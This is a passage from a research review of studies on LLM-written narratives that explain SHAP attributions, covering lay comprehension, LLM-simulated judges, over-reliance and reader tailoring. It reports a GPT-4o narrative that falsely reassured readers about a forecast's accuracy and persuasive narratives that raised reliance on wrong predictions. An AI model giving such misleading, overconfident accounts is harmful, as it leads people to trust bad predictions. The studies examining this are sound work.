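| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide on the loan (same decision as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first result is the strongest evidence that narratives help laypeople. With the narrative, 57 of the 68 chose the right summary, compared with 23 with the chart. The test suited the narratives because the prompt had told GPT-4 to end each one with a summary, which readers could match to the right answer. But narratives are meant to convey the main reasons for a prediction, and two-thirds of the people could not find those reasons in the chart.

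The second question is a less convincing test because SHAP values generally don't show what would happen if a feature changed. People may have done better with the stories because the stories gave reasons, and common sense about credit often agrees with a credit model. They would presumably have done worse if the model had learned something odd. On the third question, the stories' advantage was four people and could easily be due to chance.

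The fourth question has no right answer. It measures how often people made the same decision as the model, and the survey found that the stories had no effect on this. People can understand a decision and still disagree with it, so this result isn't a failure.

People also misjudged their own speed. In the same survey, 72.1% preferred the stories for how quickly they led to an understanding, but people took about 10.6% longer on average to answer when they had a story. This small difference may be chance, but the data showed no sign of the time saving that most of them reported.

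### Five decision tests

The title of *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) sums up its conclusion. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested whether narratives from the best-scoring design in their earlier study of 660 explanations helped with five tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote narratives for 60 weekly forecasts of one French household's electricity use. The same two language models then simulated readers with little background in statistics, making 2,730 judgements.

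No humans took part. The experiments test whether a narrative helps a language model that already has the domain context and, in the main comparisons, the SHAP values. Every condition included the same description of the household and its data, so the results don't show whether context improves a narrative.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 0.417 | 0.392 |
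| The same, with a placebo for comparison | 0.450 | 0.479 |
| Predict the effect of changed inputs | 0.533 | 0.579 |
| Estimate the error after seeing five examples | 0.364 | 0.405 |
| Recognize unusual inputs as unreliable | 0.300 | 0.150 |

In the first task, the judge estimated whether a forecast was wrong by less than 5%, 5% to 15%, 15% to 30%, or more than 30%. Adding the narrative to the SHAP values and the model's usual error made no significant difference. When the second task repeated the condition without a narrative, the score was 0.450 instead of 0.417, a larger change than adding the narrative had made.

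The judges were also bad at the task. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so answering "medium" every time would have scored 0.483, better than any condition in the first two tasks. The judges' prompt warned them not to default to a "safe" middle answer. There is also little reason to expect a narrative of attributions to help here, since attributions show what moved a forecast, not how far it is from the truth.

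One of GPT-4o's narratives shows how little readers could gain from them. For a week in November 2009, the forecast was 175 kWh, and GPT-4o wrote that "you can reasonably trust the prediction" within a margin of 25 kWh. The household used 208 kWh, 33 more than forecast. GPT-4o also wrote that the season had raised the forecast "slightly", although the season had the largest score of all, +24.

The second task added a *placebo*, a narrative written for a different week. Judges who received it scored 0.458, about the same as those with the right narrative or with none. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. They may well be right, but the effect is small, and the placebo's effect just missed the usual threshold for significance.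 In the first task, most of the rise in confidence came from adding the SHAP values and error figures together, before adding any narrative.

For the third task, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs and asked whether the new forecast would be higher, lower or about the same. For the fourth, the judge studied five earlier weeks with their true outcomes, with or without narratives, and then estimated the error for a new week that had no narrative. Narratives were associated with slightly better answers in both tasks, but the range of uncertainty includes both a small harm and a useful benefit. The results are therefore inconclusive, rather than evidence that narratives don't help.

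The narratives had a clear effect only in the fifth task, and it was harmful. The researchers replaced each week's record of recent consumption with extreme values. In the warm season, for example, the previous week's figure became about 328 kWh, a fifth above the highest on record. They then reran the forecast, computed new SHAP values, and had the language models write new narratives. Judges recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. With narratives, they also wrongly flagged fewer normal weeks, 1.7% instead of 5%, so the narratives seem to have made them less suspicious in general.

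Even perfectly faithful narratives could have done this harm, since the new SHAP values correctly described what the model did with absurd inputs. The judges' prompt included the baseline of 177 kWh but not the range of normal weeks, roughly 64 to 273 kWh, which they needed as a reference. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning before the narrative when inputs fall outside the range of the training data. A simple program can make that check without relying on a language model to notice that something is wrong.

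### Relying on wrong predictions

People *rely* on a prediction when they follow it, and they *over-rely* when they follow it even though it is wrong. An explanation that merely makes people more agreeable can still improve their average results, because most predictions are right. For a choice between two options, if the model is right in a share *a* of cases, then

change in accuracy = *a* × (extra reliance when right) − (1 − *a*) × (extra reliance when wrong)

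With a model that is right 70% of the time, if people followed both its correct and its incorrect predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy would improve by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, even though they would be no better at spotting errors.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, measured both ratings and decisions with 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Three-quarters of the participants also saw a narrative, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

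The narratives did not detectably change accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral narrative than with none, but much of the increase came from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong. This breakdown was not preregistered and needs replication, but it explains why relying more on a fairly good model did not visibly improve accuracy. Extremely persuasive narratives did not increase reliance further, and they slowed people down. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral narrative, compared with 23% for the two persuasive styles, a difference that could be due to chance.

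These narratives explained GPT-4o's own predictions from the case's features, without any attributions. Like the guessed stories about the lighthouse, they could make a wrong prediction sound as reasonable as a right one. A narrative based on SHAP values might do better if it faithfully reported an odd reason that made the reader doubt the prediction. Marusich and colleagues did not test this, and the fifth electricity task suggests that this benefit isn't guaranteed.

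*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice from AI systems that combine several kinds of data, found a more favourable balance. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% of people corrected it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations therefore improved results overall, but the researchers warn against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

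Experience with AI seems to matter too. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people changed their answer after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people without AI experience switched to it in 40.2% of cases, and in 73.3% when it came with a text explanation. Experienced people switched in 32.3% of cases, and most often with bar charts, at 59.0%. Splitting participants by both experience and type of explanation makes the individual figures less reliable, but they are a reason to worry most about fluent text for beginners, the usual audience for narratives.

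### Writing for a particular reader

The obvious response is to adapt the narrative to its reader. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that explains the same SHAP values separately to clinicians, patients and data scientists. One language model plans the text, a second writes it and a third reviews it. The team compared XstrAI with simpler systems, including two prompts that differed only in whether they described the reader. The comparison between those two prompts is a rare test of a single piece of context.

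Describing the reader as a patient lowered the average reading level of the text from school grade 14.8 to 12.8 with one language model, but only from 10.8 to 10.4 with another. The full system's texts for patients were at grade 12.1, still well above the level of about grade 6 to 8 that US health organizations commonly recommend. The reading-level formula is a crude guide because it uses only the length of words and sentences. One language model's texts for data scientists scored as easier to read than its texts for patients, perhaps because "SHAP" counts as a very short word.

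The intended reader also affected which facts the narratives included. XstrAI's texts for patients left out the exact feature values, so a patient could not compare the text with a laboratory report. Simplifying can also introduce errors. One draft for a patient listed all the main features under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke, although high blood pressure and gender had lowered the prediction. The reviewing model detected the error and returned the draft.

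Three other language models ranked the texts from all the systems. XstrAI's texts ranked highest for clinicians and patients, but for data scientists, texts from a single prompt that described the reader ranked highest. Musicco and colleagues also surveyed five people from each group. Each person read only texts written for their own group, so their ratings could not show that tailored texts beat general ones.

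The language models that judged XstrAI consistently recognized which reader each text was for. Human readers may find this harder. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions for three levels of education, and people acting as educators judged which level each answer suited. They matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing, and often thought an answer suited high school regardless of its intended level. The questions were general rather than about attributions, and GPT-4 is an old model, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a reader setting has worked without showing the text to its intended readers.

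Another approach is to let readers correct the style themselves. Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, describe each reader with four numbers between 0 and 1, for technical language, length, depth of analysis and practical advice. A language model turns a reader's comment into a change *Δ* between −1 and 1 for each number, and the system computes

new setting = old setting + 0.2 × *Δ*

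keeping the result between 0 and 1. If a doctor complained that the text was far too long, *Δ* for length might be −1, and a setting of 0.5 would drop to 0.3. The doctor could keep the technical language, which a single scale from "general" to "expert" might not allow. In small studies with three and 17 people, readers' impressions of the style agreed well with the settings. This shows that the controls work, though not that anyone understood the predictions better.

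### Laypeople, domain experts and developers

There is reasonable evidence that a narrative conveys the main reasons for a prediction to laypeople better than a SHAP chart does. It is much less certain that context adds to this benefit, because the direct comparison had only five lay participants and the explanations also differed in several other ways. Feature descriptions are still worth supplying, since a layperson may not know what GGT is. But laypeople are also the least able to notice a false reason, so a program should check the signs and values in the text before they see it.

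In the study by Truss and colleagues, people who rarely used explanation tools gained most from the added text. This fits the idea that beginners need more help. However, 59% of participants reported using such tools at least weekly, which seems implausibly high for a general sample, so some of them probably misunderstood the question. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) studied 20 users of charts and SHAP values in a machine-learning program. Novices rated the explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy, while experts more often doubted that they were complete. A novice's satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation leaves out anything important.

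There is less evidence about domain experts, such as doctors or loan officers, than about other readers. The surveys by Martens and colleagues did not include any, and the two doctors who tried ContextualSHAP rated even the bare chart fairly highly. Their preference for short texts is plausible, but two doctors can't represent a whole profession. That preference suggests leaving out familiar definitions and using the space for facts a specialist may not know, such as whether the inputs are unusual for this model. Experts are well placed to spot a false medical or financial reason, but only if the narrative keeps its added reasons separate from the model's scores.

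Model developers mostly want narratives for other people. Martens and colleagues surveyed 36 data scientists, who saw the SHAP values as well as the stories:

| Data scientists who agreed that the stories... | For their own use | For a general audience |
|---|---|---|
| are easy to interpret | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| increase confidence in understanding the prediction | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| speed up understanding | 44.4% | 88.9% |
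| are something they would be likely to use | 61.1% | 83.3% |

Six of them saw little added value because the stories mostly repeated the chart. For debugging, a developer needs all the scores, including small or odd ones that a story may leave out or explain away. One respondent suggested a more useful role for the stories, noting that it is easier to check one against the numbers than to write one from scratch. Checking requires the table to stay next to the text, at least until someone who can read the table has approved the story.
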